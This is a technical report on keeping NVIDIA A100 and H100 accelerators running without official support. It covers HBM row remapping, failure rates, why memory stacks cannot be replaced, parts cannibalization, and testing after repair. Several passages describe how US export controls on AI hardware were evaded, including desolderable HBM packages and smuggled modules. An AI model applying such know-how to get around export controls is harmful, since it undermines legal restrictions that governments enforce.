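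NVIDIA counts row remapping as having failed if a GPU needs more than 512 remaps, if a ninth row goes bad in a bank that has already had eight replaced, or if a remapped row needs remapping again. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, a GPU has 640 banks, which at eight remaps each could absorb 5,120 bad rows, ten times the overall limit. A GPU can therefore tolerate hundreds of bad rows if they are scattered across banks, but not nine in the same bank. The nvidia-smi tool reports how many banks still have spare rows, which gives the owner some warning.

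If a workshop moves a package to another board, the package's list of bad rows would stay behind in the old board's InfoROM, and the new board's InfoROM would list some other package's bad rows. NVIDIA doesn't document what happens then. A cautious technician would move the original InfoROM chip as well, or at least test all the memory afterwards.

### How often the repairs fail

The most detailed public figures come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, analyzed its error logs up to March 2025.

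| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days of operation | 895 | 146 |
| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| GPU-years per error | 32 | 10 |
| Failed remaps | 0 | 8 |
| GPUs replaced for memory faults | 0 | 2 |
| GPUs replaced because they wouldn't start | 4 | 0 |

Per GPU, H100s had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as A100s, mostly because they have more memory. Per gigabyte, the time between errors was only about a quarter shorter on the H100. Cui and colleagues suggest that a lower signaling voltage and taller, hotter memory stacks may explain the rest of the gap, but they didn't test either idea.

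The gap may be wider for the more serious double-bit errors, which made up 17 of the H100s' 24 uncorrectable errors but only one of the A100s' 34. The other 33 A100 errors were repeated single-bit errors at the same address, which the driver also treats as uncorrectable. The team calculated the number of repeated single-bit errors by subtraction, so this split depends on the logs being complete.

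On the H100s, remapping or containment kept the GPU usable after 92% of these errors. The program that hit the error still crashed, and the server often had to restart. The server was out of service for 19 hours after one double-bit error and for two minutes after another memory error.

Delta's engineers replace a GPU when it repeatedly reports failed remaps. They replaced two H100s for memory faults in 243 GPU-years of operation, or 0.8% a year. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3%. The A100s ran for 1,098 GPU-years without such a replacement, so their rate is probably below 0.3% a year.

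The eight failed remaps were probably caused by several bad rows in one bank, or by a second fault in a remapped row. Cui and colleagues instead infer that H100s were running out of spare rows, because the H100 has the same 512-remap limit as the A100 but 2.4 times the memory. However, all 608 H100s together made only 16 successful remaps in the period, so none can have reached 512 unless earlier testing had used up hundreds of rows.

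The team counted failed remaps by Xid 64, which NVIDIA's guide defines as a failure to record the remap in the InfoROM. A third possibility, then, is that the fault is in a chip on the circuit board, which a workshop could replace. A technician who sees Xid 64 should check the InfoROM before giving up on the memory.

Delta's H100s ran under mild conditions. They are the GPU half of Grace Hopper superchips, liquid cooling kept them at 37 °C on average, and they were busy 41% of the time. An air-cooled H100 that has trained models around the clock for three years may do worse, and 146 days is too short to reveal wear.

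Error rates also differ widely between sites. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, compared Delta with two other American supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter. They covered 10,693 GPUs, nearly all A100s. Polaris had about 2,556 times Delta's rate of double-bit errors. Much of this difference reflects bursts, such as the 39,144 errors on Polaris on one day in October 2023. Less than 0.53% of the GPUs in each system were affected over periods of about nine months to a year. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between errors and temperature, power or utilization.

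A few bad GPUs can therefore cause most of the errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, covered the testing period before Delta opened to users. More than 38,000 memory errors escaped containment in that period, and one GPU produced 99% of them, including a run that lasted 17 days. A Chinese data center that buys smuggled modules may have a larger share of weak GPUs than Delta, because it has to keep defective units that Delta's operators could replace at the start.

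Correctable memory errors don't always precede uncorrectable ones. Of the two GPUs on Delta that had double-bit errors during the period Zhu and colleagues studied, one had no single-bit errors all year.

### Switching off or replacing a bad channel

If a fault is too big for spare rows to cover, some newer GPUs can stop using a whole channel, which is an independent section of a memory stack. A stack has 1,024 data lines divided among 16 channels, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). An H100 with five active stacks therefore has 80 channels, each with about one gigabyte.

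On some GPUs of the H100's Hopper generation, NVIDIA can permanently disable faulty memory channels by blowing tiny fuses during the diagnostics that precede a return. The GPU then keeps working. NVIDIA introduced the procedure to avoid unnecessary returns, so customers presumably run it themselves. If so, an owner without official support who has the right diagnostic program might be able to use it too. NVIDIA doesn't specify which Hopper GPUs qualify, or whether a repaired one has less memory or uses a spare channel.

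The repair's one side effect is that drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognize the altered GPU as genuine when they check its identity for security. This can look like tampering, but a newer driver fixes the problem.

Some GPUs in the later Blackwell generation have spare memory channels. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* explains that after two row remaps in the same bank, the next uncorrectable error there triggers a switch to a spare channel, if one is left. The GPU logs Xid 160 and switches when the server restarts. If no spare is left, the GPU goes back to remapping rows until it reaches the remapping limit.

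| Extent of the fault | A100 | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | Corrected at once | Corrected at once | Corrected at once |
| One row | Spare row | Spare row | Spare row |
| One channel | No documented repair | NVIDIA can disable it on some GPUs | Spare channel on some GPUs |
| A whole stack | No documented repair | No documented repair | No documented repair |

### How a stack is attached

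Replacing a whole stack would mean separating solder joints that were not designed to be separated. Solder microbumps, typically 30 to 60 micrometres apart, connect each stack to the interposer. The balls under the package are about a millimetre apart, so about 400 microbumps at a spacing of 50 micrometres would fit in the area of one ball. More than 1,000 wires run between a stack and the GPU, and Patel and colleagues point out in their guide to high-bandwidth memory that power and control need additional connections.

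The stack itself is delicate. Its makers grind the memory chips down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, pile them up and connect them with copper columns that run through the silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars* describes two ways of joining the layers. Samsung and Micron put an insulating film between the chips and press them together with heat, one layer at a time. SK Hynix melts the solder and then seals the stack with a molding compound in a single step. Both methods fill the gaps with resin, so a workshop can't replace a single bad chip within the stack.

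The packaging company then mounts the stack on the interposer, which is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, and fills the gaps with more resin.

The next generation of memory will be even harder to work on. HBM4 doubles the number of data lines to 2,048. It still uses microbumps, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, but manufacturers expect to move eventually to hybrid bonding, which joins the chips directly, leaving no gap between them and no solder to melt.

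### What replacing a stack would involve

A technician would first have to remove the package from its board, or support the board to keep it from bending, and then cut the resin between the faulty stack and its neighbors without chipping the die. The microbumps under that stack would then have to melt while those under the die stayed solid, which is difficult because silicon conducts heat well and the parts are very close together. Even after the solder melted, the resin under the stack would still hold it in place.

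Since the old stack is useless, the technician could grind it away instead, which avoids the heat. But the grinder has to stop within a few hundredths of a millimetre of the interposer, and the package may be warped by more than that. One scratch could cut wires that serve the rest of the stack's connection or the GPU itself.

The pads then need cleaning, and the copper braid that most repairers use on circuit boards is far too coarse for this. The new stack has to land within perhaps 10 micrometres of its target. According to AMD's manual, machines for placing whole packages are typically accurate to 50 micrometres, and an error that large could line every microbump up with the wrong pad. After bonding, the technician has to refill the gap with resin, and the package must survive more heating when it goes back on the board. The earlier calculation, which suggested how difficult it is to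 get thousands of solder balls right, also applies here, but the joints are smaller and there is no practical way to touch up a bad one.

Replacing a memory stack is physically possible. Packaging factories place stacks on interposers every day, and China has companies with suitable machines. But those machines handle large batches of clean, flat, new parts. A used H100 is a single warped package full of cured resin, and its owner can't afford to lose many others while the factory works out the process.

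Research on removing bonded chips also suggests that the work is better suited to a factory. *Reworkable Die to Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes*, from the chip-bonding technology licensor Adeia, reports that a chip can be removed and replaced with electrical yields of about 95 to 100%. The technique was used on hybrid bonds that had not yet reached full strength, and it works for up to seven days after bonding at room temperature, or a month or more at −20 °C. It could help a manufacturer that catches a bad chip quickly, but it doesn't help with solder and resin that have been in place for years.

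### Do workshops already replace stacks?

Ensei, the Hong Kong company with a repair operation in Japan, makes the clearest claim to replace high-bandwidth memory, saying it uses "BGA rework to replace individual HBM stacks." Its sales page lists error-correction failures, reduced memory speed and completely dead modules among the faults it repairs.

BGA rework means removing and resoldering a package that sits on a grid of solder balls. The term covers reballing an H100, but not separating a memory stack from an interposer. The same page also advertises "HBM reflow", which would mean remelting the existing joints without installing a new stack. Ensei may be using the terms loosely for something more sophisticated, but it shows no photographs, test results or completed repairs.

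Reballing could cure some apparent memory faults without any work on the memory stacks. If a cracked solder joint under the package interrupts the memory's power, the GPU may report memory errors, and new solder balls would stop them. On Titan, a bad resistor on the circuit board had a similar effect. A repairer who honestly reports fixing an H100's memory may therefore have repaired a solder joint or a part on the board instead.

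The same caution applies to the press accounts from Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware took the Reuters report to mean that workshops can diagnose memory failures, which requires only software and some experience.

There seems to be no public account, in English or Chinese, of anyone replacing a stack on an H100 and returning it to service. Workshops have reasons to keep quiet, since some of their work may break US export law and their skill is rare and valuable. But Ensei has advertised the service openly, and it could prove the repair works without naming a customer. Tests of each stack before and after the repair, with X-rays of the same package, would be fairly convincing. Until someone publishes such evidence, an owner should treat a package with a dead stack as beyond repair.

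High accelerator prices could make replacing a memory stack worthwhile. An H100 costs far more than a single stack, which leaves some room for an expensive repair, and newer modules such as the B300 cost even more on the Chinese black market. If anyone develops a way to replace stacks, it will more likely be a packaging company working on such expensive modules than a repair shop with a hot-air machine.

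### The stacks that were meant to come off

US rules bar exports of loose memory stacks to China but allow exports of chips that contain them if the chips' computing performance is low enough. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), describes how companies used this gap. The report seems at first to show that Chinese companies already recover memory stacks.

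According to Patel and colleagues, the distributor CoAsia Electronics supplied Samsung's HBM2E stacks to Faraday, a chip design company. Faraday had SPIL package them with a cheap, simple logic chip, and shipped the result to China, where buyers could desolder the stacks for use in AI accelerators. Patel and colleagues think the packages used very weak solder with a low melting point so that the stacks would come off easily.

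They believe the solder is weak but did not confirm this by taking a package apart. They also point to a jump in CoAsia's revenue after the export controls began, which is consistent with their account but could have other causes.

Even if every detail is right, the packages were designed for easy removal of the stacks, unlike an H100's. Their makers could choose solder to suit removal, leave out the resin and space the parts generously. The stacks were new, and the logic chip was disposable, so nobody had to protect it from heat. In an H100, the solder and resin have to hold the package together for years at high power, and the logic chip, its most valuable part, sits right beside the stacks.

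Putting the recovered stacks into new accelerators was also easier than using them for repairs would have been. A factory can mount them on a fresh interposer and discard any that fail a test, while a repairer has to fit one into a used package without damaging its other parts. At most, the scheme might have given repairers a source of HBM2E stacks for the 80-gigabyte A100. The stacks wouldn't suit the H100's SXM5 module, which uses HBM3.

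Laboratories also remove memory from finished accelerators. TechInsights identified SK Hynix's chips inside a Grace Hopper package and later, in *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, examined Micron's twelve-layer stacks from a newer server. Its analysts cut and photograph the chips to study their structure and materials, so the memory doesn't have to keep working and they can destroy the GPU to reach it.

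### Running with less memory

If a technician can't replace a faulty stack, the next best option would be to run the GPU without it. Repairers already do this with gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Modders use jumper wires and a custom BIOS* describes an RTX 4090 whose cracked circuit board had lost the wiring to one memory channel. The Brazilian repairers Paulo Gomes and Jefferson Silva restored two power connections with wires, then installed altered firmware that skipped the broken channel. The repaired card had 20 of its original 24 gigabytes of memory and completed a graphics benchmark.

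The method already existed for other models. A repair channel on the Chinese video site Bilibili has shown a collection of firmware files that disable particular memory channels on cards from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 3090, according to UNIKO's Hardware, a Chinese-language technology site. The cards lose speed as well as capacity, because fewer memory channels carry data.

These files are surprising because NVIDIA has checked the authenticity of its cards' firmware since the Pascal generation of 2016, and a card with unauthorized changes normally fails to start properly. UNIKO's Hardware asked whether somebody had broken the check. The files may instead be genuine NVIDIA firmware that leaked from a factory or service center. Repairers have them for gaming cards, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent for the A100 or H100.

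The H100's hardware would probably allow it to run with a dead memory stack disabled. It already runs with one of its six stack positions inactive, and NVIDIA's fuse repair shows that some Hopper GPUs can work with individual channels disabled. But only NVIDIA can authorize this. The protection may be imperfect on older GPUs. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology blog, reports that researchers used software to remove the memory limits on the CMP 170HX, a mining card with an A100-type die. However, unlocking healthy memory is a different task from starting a GPU with a dead stack.

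Altered firmware also can't help if the fault is electrical. A stack with an internal short may pull down the supply voltage it shares with the other stacks, and a technician can't remove it the way they would remove a memory chip from a gaming card.

An H100 with four working stacks would have 64 gigabytes of memory and four-fifths of its normal memory bandwidth. It would still be worth having, but awkward for some uses. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each needs 70 gigabytes, which fits on a healthy H100 but not on this one. In a server with eight modules, software usually splits a model into equal parts, so one 64-gigabyte module would limit the other seven to 64 gigabytes each. That would cut the usable total from 640 to 512 gigabytes unless the owner divided the work unevenly.

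Owners have some options that don't require new firmware. A GPU that has failed NVIDIA's remapping test may still be usable, because the driver can keep marking bad pages as unusable. NVIDIA also lets users divide an A100 or H100 into several partitions, each with its own share of the memory. According to its guide, programs in the other partitions can keep running when one has a memory error. An owner might leave the partition with the bad memory idle and use the rest. This would suit small jobs but not training large models, and it works only if the GPU can start with the fault present. Nobody seems to have published a test of this approach.

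Roark tells Crusoe's customers to stop using a GPU after a failed remap, which is good advice when the cloud company can supply another. An isolated owner may prefer to put up with crashes. Suppose a worn GPU crashes once a week and each crash wastes an hour. Running a job alone, it loses one hour in 168, or 0.6% of its time. If eight such GPUs share a job with 56 healthy ones, any crash stops all 64, and each GPU loses eight hours a week, or nearly 5%. The worn GPUs should therefore get the small jobs. On Delta, 74% of jobs used a single GPU.

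The greater danger is a wrong answer that nobody notices. The check bits reliably detect two wrong bits in a group, but three or more can go undetected or cause the hardware to "correct" a bit that was already right. An owner who keeps using a GPU with failing memory should give it work whose results are easy to check, or repeat important calculations on a healthy one.

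## Salvaging parts from dead units

An H100 with a dead memory stack is probably beyond repair, but the board around the package may still work. Another H100 with a burnt board may have a good package. Maintenance engineers call it cannibalization when they use parts from some machines to keep others running, and they call a unit that supplies parts a donor.

### What a donor unit yields

The table ranks the parts of a dead accelerator server, starting with the easiest to reuse.

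| Part | How it comes off | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Fans, power supplies and cables | By hand or with a screwdriver | Server model, voltage, connectors |
| Complete module | Four screws, after opening the server | Socket generation, memory size, cooling type, firmware |
| Baseboard | Screws and a lift | Module generation, cooling type, connectors to the server |
| Power stages | Hot air and a preheater | Part number |
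| SXM connectors | Hot air and a preheater | Module generation |
| Complete package | Removal, reballing and resoldering | Board model and revision, firmware chip, record of bad memory rows |
| Memory stack | No proven method | Memory generation, at least |

Most of the parts in the first row fit any server of the same model. Power supplies need more care because a Hopper baseboard takes 54 volts and up to 6,860 watts, according to NVIDIA's public *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022). Cables can feed the board from any suitable 54-volt source but should be no longer than one metre.

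Modules can't move between generations. The A100 uses the SXM4 socket and the H100 uses SXM5, according to the encyclopedia article *SXM (socket)*. The H100 and H200 are more alike, and Lenovo's *Install an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* gives one procedure for both. Even if a baseboard accepted both, jobs that divide a model equally would leave the H200s' extra memory unused. Lenovo also warns that a new module may need a firmware or driver update, so an owner without access to official downloads should keep copies of the versions that work.

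Cooling can also rule out a donor. The water-cooled server in Lenovo's *Remove the H100 GPU baseboard* requires special reusable fixtures and putty pads that carry heat to the cold plates. An air-cooled module would need a cold plate to work in this server, but Lenovo forbids technicians to remove the heat sink.

A baseboard weighs about 32 kilograms with its modules, but it is a good candidate for reuse. Norton and Ober give its dimensions and connector layout so that other companies can build servers around it. NVIDIA rates the connectors between the baseboard and the server for 200 insertions, enough to move the baseboard once a month for 16 years. The rating doesn't cover the sockets that hold the modules. A dead server can also supply its management card and PCIe switch board, which Lenovo's *The H100/H200 GPU Model components* lists as separate replacements.

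A module can outlast every compatible baseboard. *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket* (Benchoff, 2025) describes a carrier board that lets an old SXM2 module, such as some V100s, run in an ordinary PCIe slot. NVIDIA keeps the socket's wiring confidential, so Benchoff bought a Chinese carrier board, traced the wiring with a multimeter, measured the board with calipers and published a design that anyone can build. The design leaves out the NVLink connector, so the modules can't exchange data directly.

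The equivalent for the H100 is much less certain. Zuhair's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs* describes an untested adapter on sale in China for 114 yuan ($16). Its connectors and the slot could together supply 525 watts, well short of the module's 700. The connectors supply 12 volts, so the adapter would also have to raise the voltage if the module takes 54 volts, as its baseboard does.

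### Moving good modules between servers

Suppose 4% of GPUs fail at random across 100 eight-GPU servers. The chance that all eight GPUs in a server still work is

0.96⁸ ≈ 0.72

so about 72 servers stay complete. The other 28 contain 32 dead GPUs and 192 good ones. If technicians gather the dead GPUs into as few servers as possible, they fill four, and the number of complete servers rises to

(800 × 0.96) ÷ 8 = 96

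About 24 of the 28 incomplete servers lack only one GPU. Technicians can take replacement GPUs from the other four servers, so the repairs require about 24 swaps.

The number of working GPUs is still 768 after the swaps, so an owner who runs only single-GPU jobs gains almost nothing. The swaps help owners who train large models and need all eight GPUs in a server.

A larger pool also keeps a greater share of servers complete. If the 100 servers are split evenly among ten data centers that can't exchange modules, only about 90 will be complete, because nearly every site has to break up one of its ten servers for spares.

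Dell's service procedure for the A100 makes this kind of pooling harder. When one GPU fails, Dell tells technicians to replace the entire baseboard, which comes with eight new GPUs attached, and not to remove any GPUs. They may therefore take away seven working GPUs along with the failed one. An owner who wants to move a single A100 has to do it without Dell's instructions. The heat sinks on these servers are separate parts, so the owner also has to clean off the old thermal material and apply new material with each move.

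### Moving good packages between boards

The same logic applies inside the module, but the work is much harder. Suppose that in 1,000 modules, 5% of packages and 6% of boards have failed, independently of one another. These rates are invented.

| What the owner does | Working modules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves every module as it is | 893 | 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.94 |
| Moves good packages to good boards | 940 | Only 940 boards work |
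| Also gets new boards | 950 | Only 950 packages work |

Of the failed modules, 57 have a good package on a bad board and 47 have a good board with a dead package. Technicians can therefore move 47 of the good packages onto good boards, which leaves ten good packages without a board.

If technicians can exchange parts freely, the scarcest part limits how many complete units they can build. They can calculate this limit by dividing the number of working parts of each type by the number one unit needs, then taking the smallest result, rounded down. In *Generalized multicomponent systems under cannibalization*, Hochberg (1973) proved a broader version that covers parts working at reduced performance. The state of the whole system then depends only on how many parts work at each level, not on where they were when other parts failed.

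Real fleets have parts that don't interchange. Simon (1972), in *The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization*, extended the mathematics to cover such restrictions. To see their effect, suppose the 1,000 modules are 500 A100s and 500 H100s:

| | Good packages | Good boards | Working modules after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 485 | 455 | 455 |
| H100 | 465 | 485 | 465 |
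| Total | 950 | 940 | 920 |

The totals are the same as before, but the owner ends up with 920 working modules instead of 940. The A100s are short of boards, and the 20 spare H100 boards can't be used for them.

The assumption of independent failures matters even more. A power stage that gets stuck on can destroy both the board and the package. If all 50 dead packages were on bad boards, 940 modules would work from the start and swapping parts would add nothing, because every good board would already have a working package. Before relying on swaps, an owner should find out how many dead modules have only one kind of fault.

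Some transfers also fail. At a success rate of 80%, the 47 attempts would add about 38 modules, for a total of 931. A failed attempt doesn't reduce the number of working accelerators, since both modules were already dead.

Repairing boards may be a cheaper way to raise the limit than making new ones. Suppose each of the 60 bad boards had just one dead power stage and no other fault. An H100's SXM5 board appears to have 61 stages, so stripping one bad board would yield 60 good stages, enough to repair the other 59 boards. The fleet would then have 999 good boards, and packages would become the scarcest part. In practice the faults would vary and some repairs would fail. But the example shows why technicians should take small parts from boards that are already bad and keep good boards whole, even when the package on them is dead.

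### The factories that move RTX 5090 chips

Chinese factories already move GPUs to new boards in large numbers, although the GPUs come from gaming cards. In *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI*, Khan describes a video of one production line. The factory tests each RTX 5090, removes the GPU and memory chips, and solders them onto a custom board. It then adds a new cooler, tests the card again and packs it for shipping. Khan thinks the factory has probably converted thousands of cards.

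Machines do most of the conversion. According to TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards*, robotic arms remove the GPUs, placement machines set them on new boards, and an automatic inspection system checks the alignment. The finished card is two slots wide, with its power connector at the end, so several fit side by side in a server. An ordinary RTX 5090 has three fans and is too large to fit this way.

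The trade began with an earlier card, the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* reported that in 2023 a user of the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba visited a factory that was dismantling and converting these cards. Some RTX 4090s take up four slots, so the conversion could double the number that fit in a rack.

These lines are good evidence that a factory can transfer GPUs at scale once somebody makes the new boards, but weaker evidence about repair. The factories start with working cards and process them all the same way, whereas a repairer gets a mix of burnt, cracked and corroded boards. The memory on these cards is also separate from the GPU, so the factory can replace a memory chip that fails the final test. Nobody has published the share of GPUs that survive the transfer.

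Soldering isn't the whole job, either. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* notes that converted cards also need suitable firmware.

### Could anyone make a board for an A100 or H100?

No third party seems to sell a board for a bare A100 or H100 package. The adapters that Benchoff and Zuhair describe carry a complete module, so they don't help when the module's own board is dead.

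The nearest thing to a spare A100 board is the CMP 170HX, an NVIDIA mining card whose board is almost identical to that of the 40-gigabyte A100 card. Used ones cost $400 to $500 in China when niconiconi reviewed it. A workshop could in principle remove the mining card's package and fit one from an A100 with a ruined board. It would have to add the power stages and inductors that NVIDIA left off, and small capacitors on 12 of the 16 PCIe lanes. NVLink would need more parts, although the board already has its edge contacts. The workshop would also have to transfer the A100's firmware chip.

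Nobody seems to have published an attempt. The method wouldn't work for the 80-gigabyte A100 or the SXM modules, which use different boards. NVIDIA's A30 might be another donor, since the same water block fits the A30, the 40-gigabyte A100 and the CMP 170HX. However, that shows only that the layouts are similar.

A working CMP 170HX may now be worth too much to take apart. In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published the software method that unlocks its memory. According to KOCPC, the method also removes the limits on computing speed and PCIe bandwidth, which niconiconi had considered impossible for the foreseeable future. A workshop that wants a board would therefore do better to look for a CMP 170HX with a dead package.

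Making a new board would be cheap compared with designing one. According to AIVON's *Deconstructing AI Servers*, a circuit-board supplier's guide, the bare board of an SXM module has about 20 layers and an area of 0.03 square metres, and costs roughly 12,000 yuan per square metre to make. That comes to about 360 yuan, or $50, before components. The designer would need circuit diagrams, which have leaked for the 40-gigabyte card, and would have to get the high-speed wiring right.

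Low demand is probably the larger obstacle. In the example above, 1,000 modules need only ten new boards, too few to pay for the design. A fleet of 100,000 modules with the same failure rates would need 1,000 boards, and the price of H100s in China might then justify the work. The RTX 5090 factories have a much easier business because every working card they can buy could fill a customer's order.

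### What salvage costs

According to *Military Aircraft* (2001), a US Government Accountability Office report, a normal aircraft repair takes two steps and a cannibalization takes four. The mechanic removes the failed part, removes a good one from the donor aircraft and fits it to the first aircraft. Later, somebody has to fit a replacement to the donor. An accelerator repair site that gets no new parts can't do the last step, but its technicians still have to open two servers to fix one.

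GAO also warned that cannibalization can create unnecessary mechanical problems and leave expensive aircraft out of use for long periods. SOFX's *Navy removing parts from idle jets, submarines to keep fleet running* describes a later GAO report, which found that missing manuals and engineering drawings limited the US Navy's ability to repair its own equipment. Accelerator repairers who depend on leaked diagrams have the same problem.

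Removing a part can damage both the part and the board it came from. Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes one repair in which northwestrepair moved the GPU, memory and firmware chip from an RTX 4080 Super with an irreparable board to a stripped RTX 4080 board from China. Whoever stripped that board had warped it badly, and weights on a hot plate did not flatten it.

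The card wouldn't start. northwestrepair removed the GPU, found one oversized solder ball, replaced the balls and put the GPU back. Two data lines were still dead, so northwestrepair removed the GPU again and found that the joints at two of its corners had never touched the board. After more work on the GPU and memory with weights and heat, the card worked.

The removals and resolderings in that account alone heated the GPU at least six times, twice the usual limit of three. A flat donor board is therefore worth paying extra for, and a technician should check the donor for warping before removing the GPU package from its old board.

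Donor boards can be scarce even for gaming cards. northwestrepair had thirteen cards waiting for one.

Salvaged parts can also be worn or defective. If all the modules entered service together, a donor's power stages have run for about as long as the ones they replace. On Titan, a whole generation of GPU boards had the same vulnerable resistor, so a donor board would have had the same defect. After a package is moved to another board, that board's serial number no longer identifies the package on it. An isolated owner should keep a separate record for each package and board of its running hours, its memory errors and how many times it has been heated. Otherwise, technicians may choose a package for transfer that has already been transferred twice.

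### Buying donor units

A donor card bought second-hand may be missing its GPU and memory. Factories that remove these parts from gaming cards sell the bare board and cooler, in 2023 sometimes for under $50, and some buyers then pass them off as complete cards. Hollow RTX 4090s and 5090s have flooded the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag*.

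Some sellers of hollow cards disclose that the chips are missing. In a forum discussion titled *Nvidia RTX 3090 sent in to repairer was missing the GPU*, one commenter reported seeing boards and coolers from such sellers on eBay for more than $300. Such a card may suit a repairer who has a good GPU and a cracked board, provided the price is fair and the replacement board is flat.

Complete cards can be misleading too. Chinese data centers have taken apart used RTX 4090D cards, refurbished them and resold them as new, according to Tech Critter's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB dumped by Chinese data centers*. Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market* describes cards sold as A100s that appear to be prototypes, with up to 96 gigabytes of memory and three power connectors instead of the standard one. Packages and boards from these cards might not work with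 standard A100 parts.

The safest check is to see the card running before paying. A Gamers Nexus viewer met a smuggler in the western United States who carries a GPU test rig in a Prius. A dead donor won't run, so the buyer should ask for photographs with the heat sink off, or measure the resistance to ground of the rail that feeds the die. That resistance is normally close to a short circuit, but should be much higher if the GPU is missing.

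Hollow A100s and H100s are probably rarer than hollow gaming cards, because nobody seems to make new boards for their packages, so there is less reason to strip a working card. That would leave fewer spare boards for repairs.

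## Testing repaired accelerators before they return to work

A repaired module that starts may still be faulty. A cracked solder joint can conduct while the GPU is cool but lose contact as it warms up. A link can run well below its normal speed, and a damaged circuit in the die can produce wrong results without an error message.

Repair records often show only that a machine worked right after the repair. In the histories that Google used to train HardwareDx, Wen and colleagues count a repair as successful if the machine passes its next test, even if it fails soon afterward.

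### Faults that ordinary tests miss

Amazon engineers call servers "grey nodes" when they pass the standard checks but slow down real jobs. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes that could also result from a poor repair. In one comparison, a GPU at 50 °C ran at 1.93 gigahertz, while another at 77 °C ran at 1.38 gigahertz, or 28% slower. Badly applied thermal paste could have this effect. Servers that drew 10 to 15% less power than average did less work, even when their clock speeds looked normal. Low power draw under full load is therefore a warning sign after a power-stage repair.

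Slow links are easy to overlook because software works around them. When one network adapter failed, NVIDIA's communication library NCCL sent that GPU's traffic through another GPU's adapter. The job kept running, but each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. Only a bandwidth test reveals a PCIe connection that has dropped to a lower speed, because the drop doesn't produce an Xid message, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 B200s.

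Wrong answers are even harder to catch. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic of a data-center GPU. Only 1.01% of the silently corrupted results were infinite or "not a number", the values that software most easily recognizes as errors. A workshop also can't expect to find every bad die, since chip factories don't. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report that defective chips get past factory tests at ten or more times the industry's target rate.

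### A test sequence

Testing the module alone before its links, and one server before several, makes a failure easier to trace. *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* (Yeruva, 2026) describes AMD's validation software, which follows this order.

Testing starts with memory. The technician records the error counts and remapped rows, then runs the long test in NVIDIA's DCGM, which also loads the processor and power circuits. A skipped test should not count as a pass, according to GSE's *Server acceptance with accelerators*. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study at Microsoft, found slowdowns in 5.6% of A100 servers with one to ten remapped errors, but in 83.3% of those with more than ten. More than ten remapped errors is therefore a good reason for extra tests, although NVIDIA allows 512 remaps before a return.

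The next test is sustained full load. The Chinese company D-Robotics has a checklist for H100s that calls for 30 to 60 minutes, with temperature, power and Xid readings every second. Google Cloud puts repaired systems through the same tests as new ones, for anything from hours to several days, but Ketkar and abhijithmp give no numerical limits. Google also screens for silent errors at this stage. A workshop could do this by running the same calculation, with the same software and inputs, on the repaired GPU and a healthy one and comparing the results.

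Test limits can be tight. In D-Robotics' *GPU Test Report* (2026), a server with eight H100s failed partly because its slowest GPU scored 52 on a computing test with a minimum of 54. But a failed test doesn't always mean the repair failed. *Working with GPUs* (2026), an engineer's blog, describes servers that exceeded an 87 °C limit after a firmware upgrade, although their GPUs had no hardware faults.

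The technician then repeatedly heats the module under load and lets it cool. There seems to be no published standard for how many cycles a repaired accelerator should survive. In the 2004 reballing study by Cipielewski and Meilunas, the one bad reworked joint lasted 748 cycles. At one cycle every half hour, 748 cycles would take almost 16 days, so a night of cycling would expose only the worst joints.

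D-Robotics checks the speed and error count of all 18 NVLinks on each H100. The usual bandwidth test is all-reduce, in which the GPUs add their numbers together and each receives the total. The hardware vendor RDP cites 450 to 480 gigabytes a second for a healthy server with eight H100s and suggests a tolerance of 5 to 10%. *Debugging InfiniBand Performance Degradation Caused by Background GPU Stress Tests*, another engineer's blog, reports about 390 gigabytes a second across four servers. These figures are informal, so a workshop should measure its own healthy servers too. AMD publishes explicit pass and fail criteria for its MI300 and later accelerators.

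The first bandwidth test should run alone, because other work distorts the result. The technician should then repeat it during heavy computation. Xiong and colleagues found A100s that passed separate computing and communication tests but slowed down when they did both at once.

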